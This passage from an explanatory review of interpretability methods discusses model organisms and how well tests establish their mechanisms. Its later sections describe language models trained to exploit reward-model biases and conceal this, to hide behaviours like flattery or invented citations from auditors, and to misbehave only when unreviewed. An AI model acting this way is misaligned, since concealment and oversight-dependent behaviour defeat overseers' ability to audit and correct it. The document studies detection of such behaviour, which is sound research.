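| Additive: total after subtracting 2.5 | 0.5, so "famous" | −0.5, so "not famous" |
| Subtractive: sum of the two scores | 2 − 2 = 0 | 2 − 1 = 1 |
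| Subtractive: outputs of the two neurons | 0 and 0, so "famous" | 1 and 0, so "not famous" |

The subtractive mechanism needs only two neurons for any number of athletes, as long as no first or last name appears in more than one pair. The additive design needs more neurons as the list grows, although only 12 for 64 athletes. The subtractive mechanism doesn't use superposition, and it discards information. Every correct pair produces the same two zeros, so later layers couldn't use them to identify the athlete.

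Ablation can reveal which mechanism a trained network uses, whereas accuracy and the pattern of errors cannot, because both references answer every pair correctly. When all hidden neurons are set to zero, the additive network rejects every pair and the subtractive network accepts every pair. In the mixed network, ablating only the neurons that push toward rejecting wrong combinations should make it accept more wrong pairs, and ablating the others should make it reject more correct ones.

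If the researchers had stopped after building the first reference, they could easily have labelled the trained network "additive", because it had the right number of neurons and some of them fitted the design. They had chosen six neurons to leave little room for any other mechanism. When they trained networks with two neurons, the subtractive mechanism appeared by itself, and did so reliably from suitable starting weights. They expect that some trained networks use only the additive mechanism, but they have not found one yet.

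### Compiled and learned graph algorithms

For a textbook algorithm, the intermediate values are known at every step, which allows a more detailed comparison. Saldyt and Kambhampati (2025), in *Mind The Gap*, compared trained and compiled versions of graph neural networks, which store a list of numbers for each node of a graph and update it with information from neighbouring nodes. They studied three algorithms:

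- Breadth-first search explores a graph outwards from a starting node, visiting all the nearest nodes before any that are further away.
- Depth-first search follows one path as far as it can, then backs up and tries the next.
- Bellman-Ford finds the shortest routes from a starting node by repeatedly checking whether a route through a neighbour would be shorter.

Effectiveness is how often a network gives the right answer, and faithfulness is how closely its internal steps resemble those of the algorithm. A compiled network has both by construction. For example, breadth-first search and the route-finding algorithm Bellman-Ford have been compiled by reserving places in each node's list for variables such as "visited" and "distance so far", and setting the attention weights to pick the neighbour that the algorithm would pick.

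The networks had learned from graphs with up to 16 nodes, where all three algorithms reached about 99% accuracy. The results below are for larger graphs. A trace is a record of the algorithm's intermediate values, which most of the networks also learned to predict.

| Algorithm | Average accuracy with traces (best run) | Average accuracy without traces (best run) |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 94.8% (99.7%) | 98.7% (100.0%) |
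| Bellman-Ford | 86.6% (92.2%) | 90.1% (91.8%) |
| Depth-first search | 11.8% (21.0%) | 16.5% (20.6%) |

Behaviour alone is enough to reject the claim that the networks implement depth-first search for graphs of any size, even though they looked nearly perfect on familiar sizes. Saldyt and Kambhampati tested whether the longer and more complicated traces of depth-first search were to blame. When they retrained breadth-first search on traces that visited one neighbour at a time, accuracy was still 92.9%. Depth-first search with simpler traces stayed at 11.7%. They take this as support for their hypothesis that neural networks learn algorithms with many parallel steps more easily than algorithms that must run in sequence.

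The breadth-first networks are more instructive for a designer because they would pass most behavioural tests. Saldyt and Kambhampati measured faithfulness by how accurately a network predicted the algorithm's trace and how closely its attention matched the correct algorithm's. For both breadth-first search and Bellman-Ford, the trace predictions were good only in the early steps, and the attention patterns were barely similar at the start and then diverged. Across training runs, they found no strong relationship between effectiveness and faithfulness, so choosing the most accurate run would not reliably have identified the most faithful one.

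Traces also helped less than hoped in teaching the intended steps. The averages in the table are slightly higher without them, but the first column mixes runs with somewhat different settings, so the traces may not be the cause. The networks didn't need traces to reach high accuracy on two of the algorithms. A designer who supervises intermediate values therefore still has to check whether the network uses them to produce its answer.

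Neither measure of faithfulness is conclusive. As Saldyt and Kambhampati note, a breadth-first network may keep track of the visited nodes but fail to use that information to predict the trace correctly. The compiled attention pattern is also only one way to run the algorithm. For example, when several neighbours are available, the compiled breadth-first network picks the lowest-numbered one, but a network could get the same answer by postponing that choice. Swapping the component that supposedly stores "visited" between two runs would test the claim more directly.

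A reference can also depend on features that the trained network doesn't have. The standard architecture uses edge lengths to determine which neighbour a node attends to, but has no natural way to add those lengths to the node's stored values. Saldyt and Kambhampati therefore suspect that trained Bellman-Ford networks compute distances in their final output layers. Their compiled version adds a direct route for the lengths. When they trained networks with the same addition, average accuracy rose from 86.6% to 90.7%, but the best run rose only from 92.2% to 92.7%. The designer should train the organism with the same architecture as the reference before treating a mismatch as evidence of a different algorithm.

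They also suggest comparing a trained network with simpler programs that are imperfect in the same way it is. In the work on ALTA, for example, transformers trained to tell whether a string has an odd number of ones behaved like a program that adds up the ones and then checks whether the total is odd, rather than like the step-by-step program that works for strings of any length. An imperfect reference gives the designer a specific alternative to test, while a low score against the perfect program shows only that the network differs from it.

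A network may fail to learn the compiled mechanism even when it is large enough to implement it. Saldyt and Kambhampati compiled Bellman-Ford into a network of about 500 parameters, then trained networks of that size from 1,024 random starting points. Average accuracy was 74.4% with the added route for edge lengths and 39.0% without it. The best run with the route reached 88.8%.

Training from the compiled weights doesn't guarantee that the organism keeps the intended mechanism either. In two sets of runs that trained compiled networks further, accuracy fell to an average of about 81% in one and 82% in the other, and it varied widely with the order of the training examples. Some runs stayed at or near 100%, but accuracy alone doesn't show that they kept the compiled steps. A designer who trains a compiled organism further therefore has to check it again.

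## Language models trained to have a hidden objective, belief or secret

The organisms in the last two sections could be compared with a program, a graph or a set of hand-built weights. For a language model with a planted objective or belief, the designer usually has only a one-sentence description, such as "it wants high scores from reward models" or "it believes that cakes bake at 450°F". The description doesn't specify any internal components, so the designer doesn't know what to ablate or swap. Training on behaviour alone could also have produced a collection of separate habits that fit the description.

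### From a sentence to a testable claim

The causal graph for a belief about baking cakes would have a single variable for the baking temperature, which would affect everything that depends on it, such as recipes, oven settings and advice about burns. In the alternative mechanism, the model has memorised a separate answer for each kind of question, and there is no shared temperature variable.

Behaviour that suggests a planted objective could similarly come from a list of learned habits. A model with the objective of getting high scores would estimate how each possible answer would score and choose accordingly, whereas a model with only habits would add certain features to its answers because training had rewarded them. Some model organisms are trained to give clues about a secret word without revealing it, and these may only have memorised a set of clues.

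Most checks on these organisms test whether the planted behaviour appears in situations that training didn't cover, where the intended mechanism and a short list of habits may produce different behaviour. If it appears there, that is evidence against the habits, but it doesn't show where the model stores the variable or whether there is only one.

### An objective or a list of habits

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, built a model organism whose intended mechanism can be tested. A reward model, the network that scores a language model's answers during training, can have biases, favouring some features whether or not they improve the answer. Marks and colleagues trained a language model on documents describing these biases, then on demonstrations of how to exploit only some of them. They measured whether the model also exploited the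 biases it had never seen demonstrated. A model that had memorised only the demonstrated habits should not exploit the others.

Anthropic later released an *open source replication of the auditing game model organism*, based on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. It uses the same three stages of training as the original. The model is first trained on documents, which describe 52 biases in this version, then trained to exploit biases, and finally trained to conceal this when questioned. Its developers also tested the model outside its training distribution and concluded that it had internalised the objective of pleasing reward models.

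The undemonstrated biases rule out only the simplest rival. This table adds two tests that a designer could run by changing the prompt:

| What the model learned | Bias described but never demonstrated | New bias, described only in the prompt | Demonstrated bias that the prompt says has been fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A habit for each demonstrated bias | Ignores it | Ignores it | Still exploits it |
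| A habit for each described bias | Exploits it | Ignores it | Still exploits it |
| A general aim of scoring well | Exploits it | Exploits it | Stops |
| A rule to do whatever a text says reward models favour | Exploits it | Exploits it | Stops |

The original test doesn't rule out that the model learned a separate habit for each described bias, because the documents covered the undemonstrated biases too. A copy of the model saved after the document stage is a useful control. If that copy already exploits the undemonstrated biases, the documents alone are enough to explain the behaviour. If the model starts exploiting them only after training on demonstrations of other biases, the habits must have something in common, which could be an objective or a switch that turns on everything in the documents at once.

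The last two rows of the table contain the same predictions. To separate them, the designer could show the model a set of scored answers and let it infer the bias. A model that aims for high scores has a reason to use that bias, while a rule about stated preferences doesn't apply because no preference has been stated.

The number of biases held back also limits the evidence. A designer who tests four held-back biases on 500 prompts each has only four trials of whether the behaviour extends to a new bias. Prompts written from a few templates have the same limitation.

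A successful audit doesn't settle the question either. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that Marks and colleagues asked four teams to investigate their model without telling them its objective, and that three found it. But a team that finds traces of documents about reward-model biases would probably give the same description whichever row of the table is correct.

### How deeply a model holds an implanted fact

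Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested planted beliefs more broadly. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, into Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Some were plausible news stories, and others were absurd, such as gravity following an inverse cube law. Their main method was synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on generated articles, textbooks and other documents that treat the fact as true. For each fact, they used 40,000 such documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. For comparison, they tried stating the fact in the model's prompt and editing particular weights.

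They call a belief deep if the model uses it in related tasks, keeps it when challenged, and represents it internally as it represents things it learned normally. The weight edits did poorly throughout. The other two methods gave more informative results:

| Check | Example or procedure | Fact stated in the prompt | Fact taught by documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use in related tasks | Write code for a smart oven, or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget | Mostly used the fact | Mostly used the fact |
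| Challenge | Tell the model it was taught something false, or have another model argue with it for four turns | Often abandoned the fact | Mostly kept it, except for some absurd facts |
| Standard truth probe | Apply a classifier trained on ordinary true and false statements | Mostly classified the fact as true | Mostly classified the fact as true |
| Adversarial probe | Train a classifier specifically to detect implanted falsehoods | Usually detected the fact | Detected most facts, but missed the most plausible |

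A truth probe is a simple classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether a statement is true. The standard probe classified as true most facts that the model had only read in its prompt, although the model often abandoned them when challenged. Passing this probe is therefore weak evidence of a lasting belief, because the model may only be treating the statement as true temporarily.

Some document-trained models also applied a fact in one setting and rejected it in another. The gravity model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text. This looks more like a habit tied to physics problems than a single belief underlying all its answers. A designer who tested only physics problems would have concluded that the model believed the law.

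For the adversarial probe, Slocum and colleagues used a smaller model and taught it 20 false facts and 20 true ones. They added 20 facts that they hadn't implanted, trained the probe on 59 of the 60 topics, and tested it on the remaining one. Without the implanted true facts, the probe could have succeeded by detecting anything the model had learned from generated documents. The probe missed all the invented events dated after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five dated before.

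A probe may detect an implanted fact even if the model believes it. Slocum and colleagues found that one probe relied partly on how normal a statement seemed, and that the generated documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages did. The probe could therefore have been detecting the documents' style. Failure to detect a fact is also limited evidence, because these probes look for a single direction in the activations and could miss a more complicated difference.

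A planted belief can also fail to have an effect its designers expected. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes training Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring to get high scores) as compatible with good behaviour. A model that accepted this might learn to exploit flaws without becoming worse in other ways. According to the paper's subtitle, the documents didn't prevent the wider misbehaviour. The belief may have been shallow, or real but unable to prevent the change. Slocum and colleagues tested isolated facts and caution that their findings may not extend to beliefs about values.

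### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to compare ways of finding hidden behaviours. It contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, each trained to have one of 14 behaviours, including flattery, inventing citations and subtly favouring Russia's interests. They taught each behaviour to some models with example conversations and to others with 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which the model had shown it. They then trained each model not to admit its behaviour, using one of two methods, so there are four versions for each behaviour.

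To check that the training had worked, they generated scenarios designed to bring out each behaviour and tested every model on 50 of them. Another language model scored the responses from 0 to 10, and a score of 5 or more counted as showing the behaviour. Every organism showed its behaviour more often than the original model did. This shows that the training had an effect, but it is a weak standard for labelling a model as having the behaviour. For a conditional behaviour, such as giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, the designer also needs to measure how often the behaviour occurs without the trigger, as in Wang and colleagues' scheme.

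Before the training against confession, the models often confessed their behaviour, which Sheshadri and colleagues take as further evidence that the behaviour was there. This evidence is weaker for the document-trained models, because a model can repeat a description it has read even if the description doesn't affect its behaviour. A confession from a model trained only on example conversations is more informative, but the document-trained models confessed more readily, at least after the training against confession. The Pando organisms that gave false explanations also show that a confession cannot replace a test.

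The labels may also be incomplete. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't remove the original Llama model's quirks, so an auditor could correctly report one and get no credit.

The auditing agent's success in finding the behaviour depended heavily on how the model was trained. Across tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group, which was trained on documents and had the weaker training against confession. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on models trained on example conversations with the stronger training against confession. Szablewski and colleagues point out that AuditBench doesn't ensure that different versions show a behaviour equally strongly, so some models may be harder to audit only because they misbehave less often.

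### The Model Organism Lottery

Szablewski and colleagues designed their 61 organisms to rule out that explanation. They used two base models with about a billion parameters each, OLMo2-1B and gemma-3-1b-it, and three quirks. One set of models repeats eight false facts about baking cakes, another prefers Italian food, and a third brings up submarines in military discussions.

Szablewski and colleagues used seven training methods. Six of them used pairs of better and worse answers, example conversations, or documents, with each type of data either alone or mixed with an equal amount of unrelated data. For the seventh, called integrated training, they added answer pairs with the quirk to the data from a late stage of OLMo's original training and reran that stage, which is closer to how a quirk might arise by accident.

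They matched how often the models showed each quirk by adjusting the amount of training and the learning rate, then checked the match on 435 new prompts that should trigger it. For the OLMo models in the main comparison, the results were:

| Quirk | Original model | Trained models |
|---|---|---|
| False cake facts | 3.2% | 23.4% to 30.6% |
| Italian food | 3.0% | 9.2% to 14.5% |
| Submarines | 20.7% | 74.9% to 80.5% |

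The models match less closely on the Italian-food quirk than the 5.3-percentage-point gap between their lowest and highest rates suggests. The original model's rate was already 3.0%, so training added 6.2 points in the lowest-rate model and 11.5 points, almost twice as much, in the highest. The automated judge also disagreed with the reference labels on 11.4% of its Italian-food decisions during validation, compared with about 1% for the other two quirks.

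Szablewski and colleagues measured leakage with 1,000 general prompts that shouldn't trigger the quirk. The trained models in the main comparison showed the quirk on 0.14% of these prompts on average, and on 1.0% at most. But general prompts don't test cases that nearly match the trigger, and the judge's criteria exclude some leaks. For the submarine quirk, a response counted only if it had a military setting and mentioned submarines, so a model that brought up submarines in a conversation about fishing would have a leakage rate close to zero.

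Szablewski and colleagues also asked a language model to guess each quirk from ordinary outputs. They left the document-trained OLMo submarine models out of the main results because the language model guessed their quirk too well, and they left out the Gemma counterparts too.

They then tried four interpretability methods:

- Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
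- Activation steering adds the average difference between the organism's and the original model's activations back into the organism, which exaggerates whatever training changed. A language model then guesses the quirk from the results.
- The logit lens translates activations into words the model might produce.
- The Jacobian lens does the same but corrects for how activations change from layer to layer.

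Success varied widely within each quirk, and no ranking of the training methods held for every quirk, interpretability method and base model. Integrated training was the most consistent at hiding quirks. Its models scored lowest or nearly lowest with activation oracles and steering for every quirk, although the logit lens did better on the Italian-food version. Mixing in unrelated data didn't reliably hide a quirk. Across eight comparisons using activation oracles, it clearly lowered accuracy in two, raised it in two, and made little difference in four.

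Szablewski and colleagues also trained 96 "student" models on the outputs of other organisms or of models prompted to show a quirk. Each student started from a different base model from its teacher's, to avoid hidden signals that can pass between models of the same type. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the directly trained organisms but only 16.3% of the time in their students, even though the students showed it about as often. For students of models trained on answer pairs, accuracy was 5.6%.

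### Equal behaviour and unequal readability

These differences were probably not just noise. When Szablewski and colleagues retrained the cake models on the same data in a different order, the interpretability scores changed much less than between training methods. If all the organisms for a quirk had the same internals, a method should work about equally well on each. Large differences in its success are therefore evidence that the internals differ, and a designer shouldn't assume that one label describes them all at the level of components.

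But the difference may be unrelated to how the model produces the quirk. Suppose two organisms each have a neuron that favours Italian dishes whenever its activation exceeds 0.7. In the first organism, the activation is 1 on text about food and 0 on all other text. In the second, it is 1.4 on text about food and 0.4 on all other text. Both organisms detect food and then favour Italian dishes, so their mechanism is the same at that level of detail. However, a method that reads activations on unrelated text can find the neuron only in the second organism, because in the first its activation on such text is 0. Szablewski and colleagues ran their activation oracles on such unrelated text.

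Organisms with different mechanisms can also be equally easy to read if they have the same constant activation on unrelated text. This could happen with an organism that has separate habits for recipes, restaurants and dinner parties and one that has a single general preference.

Organisms that show a quirk equally often may still differ in which prompts trigger it. Two of the Italian-food organisms, one with integrated training and one trained only on documents, each showed the quirk on 50 of the 435 prompts (11.5%), but the two sets need not overlap. One model might favour Italian food in recipes and the other in restaurant recommendations. Running each prompt many times on both models and comparing the rates prompt by prompt would reveal this.

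The readable traces in a model organism's activations can come from the topic of its training data. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared 33 organisms with their original models on the first few words of random web text. The average difference in activations revealed what the training data was about, and adding that difference to the activations while the model generated text made the output resemble the data. They suspect that the organisms overfit because their training data all shares one topic. If an organism was trained on documents that give a false temperature for baking cakes, a method that reports "cake baking" may therefore have detected only the subject of the documents, not how the model uses the false temperature.

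### Testing for a shared circuit

Copying activations between organisms tests more directly whether they share a mechanism. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) did this for emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of harmful answer starts to misbehave on unrelated topics. They finetuned three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. If all three models misbehave through the same components, it is less likely that each learned its own unrelated list of habits.

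Haseeb and Tahir looked for a direction in each model's activations that separated misaligned answers from aligned ones, using 50 prompts with one answer of each kind. They then copied the output of one attention head at a time from the finetuned model into the original, and measured how far this moved the original's activations along that direction at layer 23. They ranked 368 heads this way for each model, and three heads were in the top five for all three models.

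If the rankings were unrelated, three lists of five would almost never have a head in common. But the models all started from the same weights, and Haseeb and Tahir used the same 50 pairs of answers for each, all written by the medical model. Some heads may also respond strongly to any finetuning. Ranking the heads of a harmlessly finetuned model the same way would test this.

They next replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with what the original model would have produced at the same point. This ablation undoes the effect of finetuning at those heads and leaves the rest of the model alone. For comparison, they did the same with ten random sets of heads from the same layers.

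| Organism | Misaligned answers, no change | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The answers remained coherent, so the replacement didn't simply break the models. The financial and sports results are strong evidence that the selected heads contribute to the misbehaviour. The medical result is weaker, because replacing the top heads lowered the rate by only 10.6 points more than replacing random heads did, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 to 20.2. All these figures come from nine prompts, with 16 answers to each.

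The five heads are only part of the mechanism, since 11% to 23% of answers were still misaligned without them. In the reverse test, copying all five into the original model moved its activations only about 22% of the way towards the medical model's along the misalignment direction, and about half of the way for the other two models. Haseeb and Tahir don't claim to have found a complete circuit.

Finally, they copied the outputs of the three shared heads from one finetuned model into another. This is like an interchange intervention, except that the activations come from a different network instead of a different input. They measured how much more probable a misaligned answer was than an aligned one under each model. On average, the copied outputs restored between 59% and 119% of the effect of the model's own heads. The lowest figure came from copying the medical model's heads into the financial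 model.

The shared heads therefore pass on similar information in the three models. They may not compute it the same way, because a head's output depends on its input from earlier layers, and each finetuned model could produce that input differently. Haseeb and Tahir measured preferences between fixed answers in this experiment, so the result may not hold when the models write their own answers.

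### Matched controls

A model organism differs from its original model in more than the planted behaviour. For example, training a model on harmful medical advice also exposes it to thousands of additional medical conversations in a particular style. A matched control goes through the same training with harmless answers, so it should acquire the same changes except for the planted behaviour.

| Comparison | What can explain a difference |
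|---|---|
| Organism and original model | Topic, style, amount of training and planted behaviour |
| Control and original model | Topic, style and amount of training |
| Organism and control | Planted behaviour, and anything the designer failed to match |

If an interpretability method outputs "medical advice" for both the organism and the control, it has found the topic. If it outputs "advice that downplays danger" only for the organism, it has probably found something that the harmful answers added. Likewise, if ablating a component changes both models' answers equally, the component is probably not specific to the planted behaviour.

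Haseeb and Tahir trained a fourth model on good medical advice as a control. Undoing its finetuning at the harmful medical model's top five heads changed its preference score by only 0.004. In the harmful medical model, undoing the finetuning at just the three shared heads changed the score by 0.057, although on a different set of answers. This suggests that the heads matter because of the harmful training, not the medical topic. But the control was tested on only ten pairs of answers, so Haseeb and Tahir don't treat it as proof that the heads are specific to misalignment.

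In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) made a control for each of five model organisms. The organisms behave badly, for instance by leaving out a serious risk, only when the system prompt indicates that nobody will review the response. The controls were trained on the same user prompts, including cases with no review, but always with good answers. Kane and colleagues tried ten attacks to draw out the bad behaviour, such as writing the start of the model's answer for it. They collected 100 responses from each model to each attack and could not distinguish the organisms from the controls.

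They then trained all ten models on 450 obvious examples of the bad behaviour, without the prompt that normally triggers it, and allowed only a small share of the parameters to change. With 5% of parameters adjustable, every organism picked up its behaviour faster than its control did. With too many adjustable parameters, the difference disappeared because the controls could also learn the behaviour. The organisms' weights therefore contained something relevant to the behaviour that the ten attacks had missed.

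The experiment doesn't establish why the organisms learned faster than the controls. The sentences may have been familiar to them, because they had already practised writing bad answers and the controls had not. The controls also had less training overall, since they had only about half as many examples (3,594 against 7,188 for the risk behaviour) and every model went through its data five times. A stricter control would train for the same number of steps as the organism and would also read the bad answers, perhaps as quotations to criticise. If the organism still learned faster than that control, familiarity and extra training would be much less likely explanations.

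## What a passed check establishes when several mechanisms fit

Passing any of the checks so far rules out only the mechanisms that would have produced a different result. What a designer can conclude depends on which alternatives to the intended mechanism remain and whether any test could still rule them out.

### How rivals survive

| How the mechanisms differ | Example | What separates them |
|---|---|---|
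| They give different outputs on inputs that nobody has tested | Tracking bracket depth, or counting brackets and checking both ends | Running the inputs on which they disagree |
| They give the same output on every input but use different intermediate variables | h, or g and k, in the a, b, c example | Swapping or ablating components, or reading their activations |
| They compute the same intermediate variable in different ways | Two ways of computing h | Intervening on the parts that compute h, or reading the weights |

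More behavioural testing helps only with the first row. Swaps of h help with the second row but not the third, however many the designer runs.

For example, two networks can both compute h = (a AND b) on bits. The first uses a single neuron, h = ReLU(a + b − 1). The second has an extra neuron, e = ReLU(a − b), which fires only when a is 1 and b is 0. This network computes h = ReLU(a − e).

| a | b | First network: h = ReLU(a + b − 1) | Second network: e = ReLU(a − b) | Second network: h = ReLU(a − e) |
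|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The h neuron has the same activation in both networks on every input. If the later steps are also identical, all 64 swaps of h and any ablation of h give the same results in both networks. The designer can then distinguish the networks only by examining how h is computed. For example, setting e to zero in the second network turns h into a copy of a, which changes the output for a=1, b=0, c=0. No neuron in the first network behaves like this.

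The extra neuron can also make a correct label look wrong. If the label lists only the h neuron, e counts as outside the circuit, and swapping e between inputs changes the output for 8 of the 64 pairs. The label is still right about h, but it needs to include e among the components that compute h.

The input domain matters here too. If a and b can be fractions, an ordinary behavioural test is enough to tell the networks apart. For a = b = 0.6 and c = 0, the first network has h = 0.2 and the second has h = 0.6, so with an output threshold of 0.5, the first outputs 0 and the second outputs 1.

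### Counting the explanations of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) measured how many explanations pass the usual tests. They borrowed the term identifiability from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data determine a single set of parameters. Their networks were small enough that they could test a very large number of candidate explanations. The main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

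They searched in two directions. In the first, they listed every possible circuit, ran each one without the rest of the network, and kept those that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for a logic gate that matched each neuron's activations. In the second, they started from a formula for XOR and looked for neurons that matched its intermediate steps with an IIA of 100%.

The first search found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of about 536 interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. The second search covered only two formulas and found 159 ways to map them onto the network, including at least one for each. In another XOR network, a search over 56 formulas found perfect mappings for four.

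As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second, excluding networks with no valid explanation. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one interpretation of a circuit. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the numbers, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

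Many of these explanations would fail a further test. Méloux and colleagues list 24 interpretations of one circuit, and two of them differ only in the gate at the output. If u and v are the two neurons before the output, the output is NOT u in one interpretation and (v AND NOT u) in the other.

| XOR inputs | u | v | NOT u | v AND NOT u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
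| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The two gates disagree only when u and v are both 0. No input produces that combination, but a swap can. If the designer runs the network on 0, 1 and copies in v from a run on 1, 1, the output should stay at 1 under the first interpretation and drop to 0 under the second. Both interpretations passed because the first search never intervenes on activations inside the circuit. Its weak requirements are part of the reason its totals are so large.

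The second search is harder to dismiss, since it already uses swaps. Some of its mappings may be compatible, because a network can pass a variable from one layer to the next and so hold it in both. Some of the four successful formulas could also be rearrangements of each other. But even perfect IIA on every pair evidently doesn't guarantee that only one explanation remains.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that several explanations may be acceptable if all of them help people predict or control the network, much as physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that make the same predictions. For researchers who want a single explanation, they suggest stricter criteria, including a causal reason for leaving out each omitted component. In their experiments, preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one. They accept that these were toy networks, but argue that anyone who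 expects the problem to disappear in larger ones should show why.

The designer of an organism is in a better position than their searches suggest. If the designer names the site of h before running any test, whether that claim passes and the listed rivals fail matters more than how many other sites would also have passed. That number matters a great deal when the designer has to search for the site afterwards, as with most organisms made from language models.

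### How an unrestricted map can fit any algorithm

A searched site depends on an alignment map, and Sutter and colleagues proved that a sufficiently flexible map can make almost any network match any algorithm. The map can be any reversible function of a layer's activations. The theorem needs five assumptions:

| Assumption | Why it helps |
|---|---|
| The inputs are countable, meaning that someone could number them one by one, as with texts | Most possible activations never occur, so the map can use them for other purposes |
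| Every layer has different activations for different inputs | Each layer still contains a complete record of the input |
| In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output | The map can always find an activation that produces the output it needs |
| The algorithm's steps fit into the network's layers in the right order, with at least one spare neuron per layer | The spare neuron can hold the record of the input |
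| The network solves the task | Swaps that shouldn't change anything already give the right output |

The proof builds the map one layer at a time. At each layer, the map must expose the value of the algorithm's variable, preserve the information about earlier variables, and make the rest of the network give the right output after a swap.

In the a, b, c example, suppose a layer has a different activation for each of the eight inputs but no component that computes h. The map splits the activation into two parts, the value of h and a record of the whole input. We swap h from the source a=0, b=1, c=1 into the base a=1, b=1, c=0. The result combines h = 0 with a record of an input whose h is 1. No input produces that combination, so the map can assign it any unused activation. The map assigns it one that makes the later layers output 0, as the high-level model predicts.

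There are eight such impossible combinations, one for each base input, so the map needs only an eight-row lookup table. When the source and base have the same h, the map returns the base's normal activation and the network gives its usual correct answer. All 64 swaps then succeed because of the table.

The theorem establishes that a suitable map exists, but a search may not find it. In the object-matching task, Sutter and colleagues tried to align networks to an algorithm that stores the identity of the first object. The accuracy of their flexible maps stayed near chance (50%), probably because the maps were too small.

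More worryingly, a flexible map reached perfect IIA in untrained language models. The models had 31 million to 410 million parameters and came from Pythia, a family with saved copies from different stages of training. Only the larger ones learned the IOI task. Before training, the map reached perfect IIA at every size, and IIA was lower in fully trained copies of the two smallest models. The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect IIA at every stage. The theorem does not cover the untrained models because it assumes that the network solves the task.

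Even without a lookup table, matching results under interventions doesn't establish where a variable is. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes this point about exact transformations, which require only that the two models agree under corresponding interventions. Locating the variables also requires assigning each one a separate group of the network's parts. Designers who assign variables to components before training have already done this, so they don't need to worry about a lookup table. Sutter and colleagues' result is mainly a problem for labels that come from a search.

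### Restricting the map, or asking it to generalise

One remedy is to allow only simple maps, though Sutter and colleagues say they know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. Their theorem doesn't apply to linear maps, but a linear map is the right choice only if the network stores the variable linearly, which is part of what the designer wants to find out.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), a philosophical reply, accepts the theorem but questions what follows from it. The paper describes a circuit for the object-matching task that computes whether the first pair matches and, separately, the final answer, but never computes whether the second pair matches. A map can still recover that variable, because the second pair matches exactly when the circuit's two values are equal. The paper counts this as implementing the usual algorithm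 in a minimal sense, since the map gives control over the outputs. But it argues that a good explanation should also predict what the system will do with new inputs or after more training.

Its example is a child who has learned to compare pairs of shapes and pairs of faces. If the child has a general idea of "same", that idea should also apply to arrows pointing up or down. An organism's designer can run a similar test by searching for a variable with one set of objects and then testing swaps of that variable with another set. Sutter and colleagues did this with names in the IOI task. Flexible maps had low IIA on test sentences whose names were absent from the search. The same maps had done well on held-out sentences with familiar names, so a random split into training and test pairs isn't enough to show that a map generalizes to new objects.

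*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can also mislead. A network's activations may contain one direction that separates the inputs by some property and another that changes the output. If the network never connects the two, a map can connect them by mixing them into one variable. Swapping that variable then changes the output according to a property that the network wasn't using for this purpose. The subspace illusion is a special case in which the property has no route to the output at all. In the general case, the network may use both directions, but not together.

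They first tried this with a rule that no competent model should follow, in which a man "is" and a woman "are". Pythia-1b doesn't make verbs plural for female subjects, but they used a map to find a variable that made it appear to. The map was a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of just two dimensions, only slightly more flexible than the rotations in ordinary DAS.

Their second case is one that a benchmark could easily include. In 27 + 64 = 91, adding the last digits produces a carry, and in 18 + 11 = 29 it doesn't. If Llama 3.1 8B stores the carry as a variable, copying it from the second sum into the first should change 91 to 81. Rotations alone had failed to find such a variable, but the slightly more flexible map succeeded. Three further tests suggest that the map had created the connection:

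- The direction that separated sums with and without a carry was at right angles to the one that changed the answer by ten. For ordinary agreement between subjects and verbs, which the model does perform, the inputs already lay in the regions that produced the matching outputs.
- Removing both dimensions lowered accuracy on two-digit sums only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions left it at 99.12% on average, with a spread of 0.13 points.
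- The same kind of map could also use the carry to change the answer by amounts other than ten, which a real carry has no reason to do.

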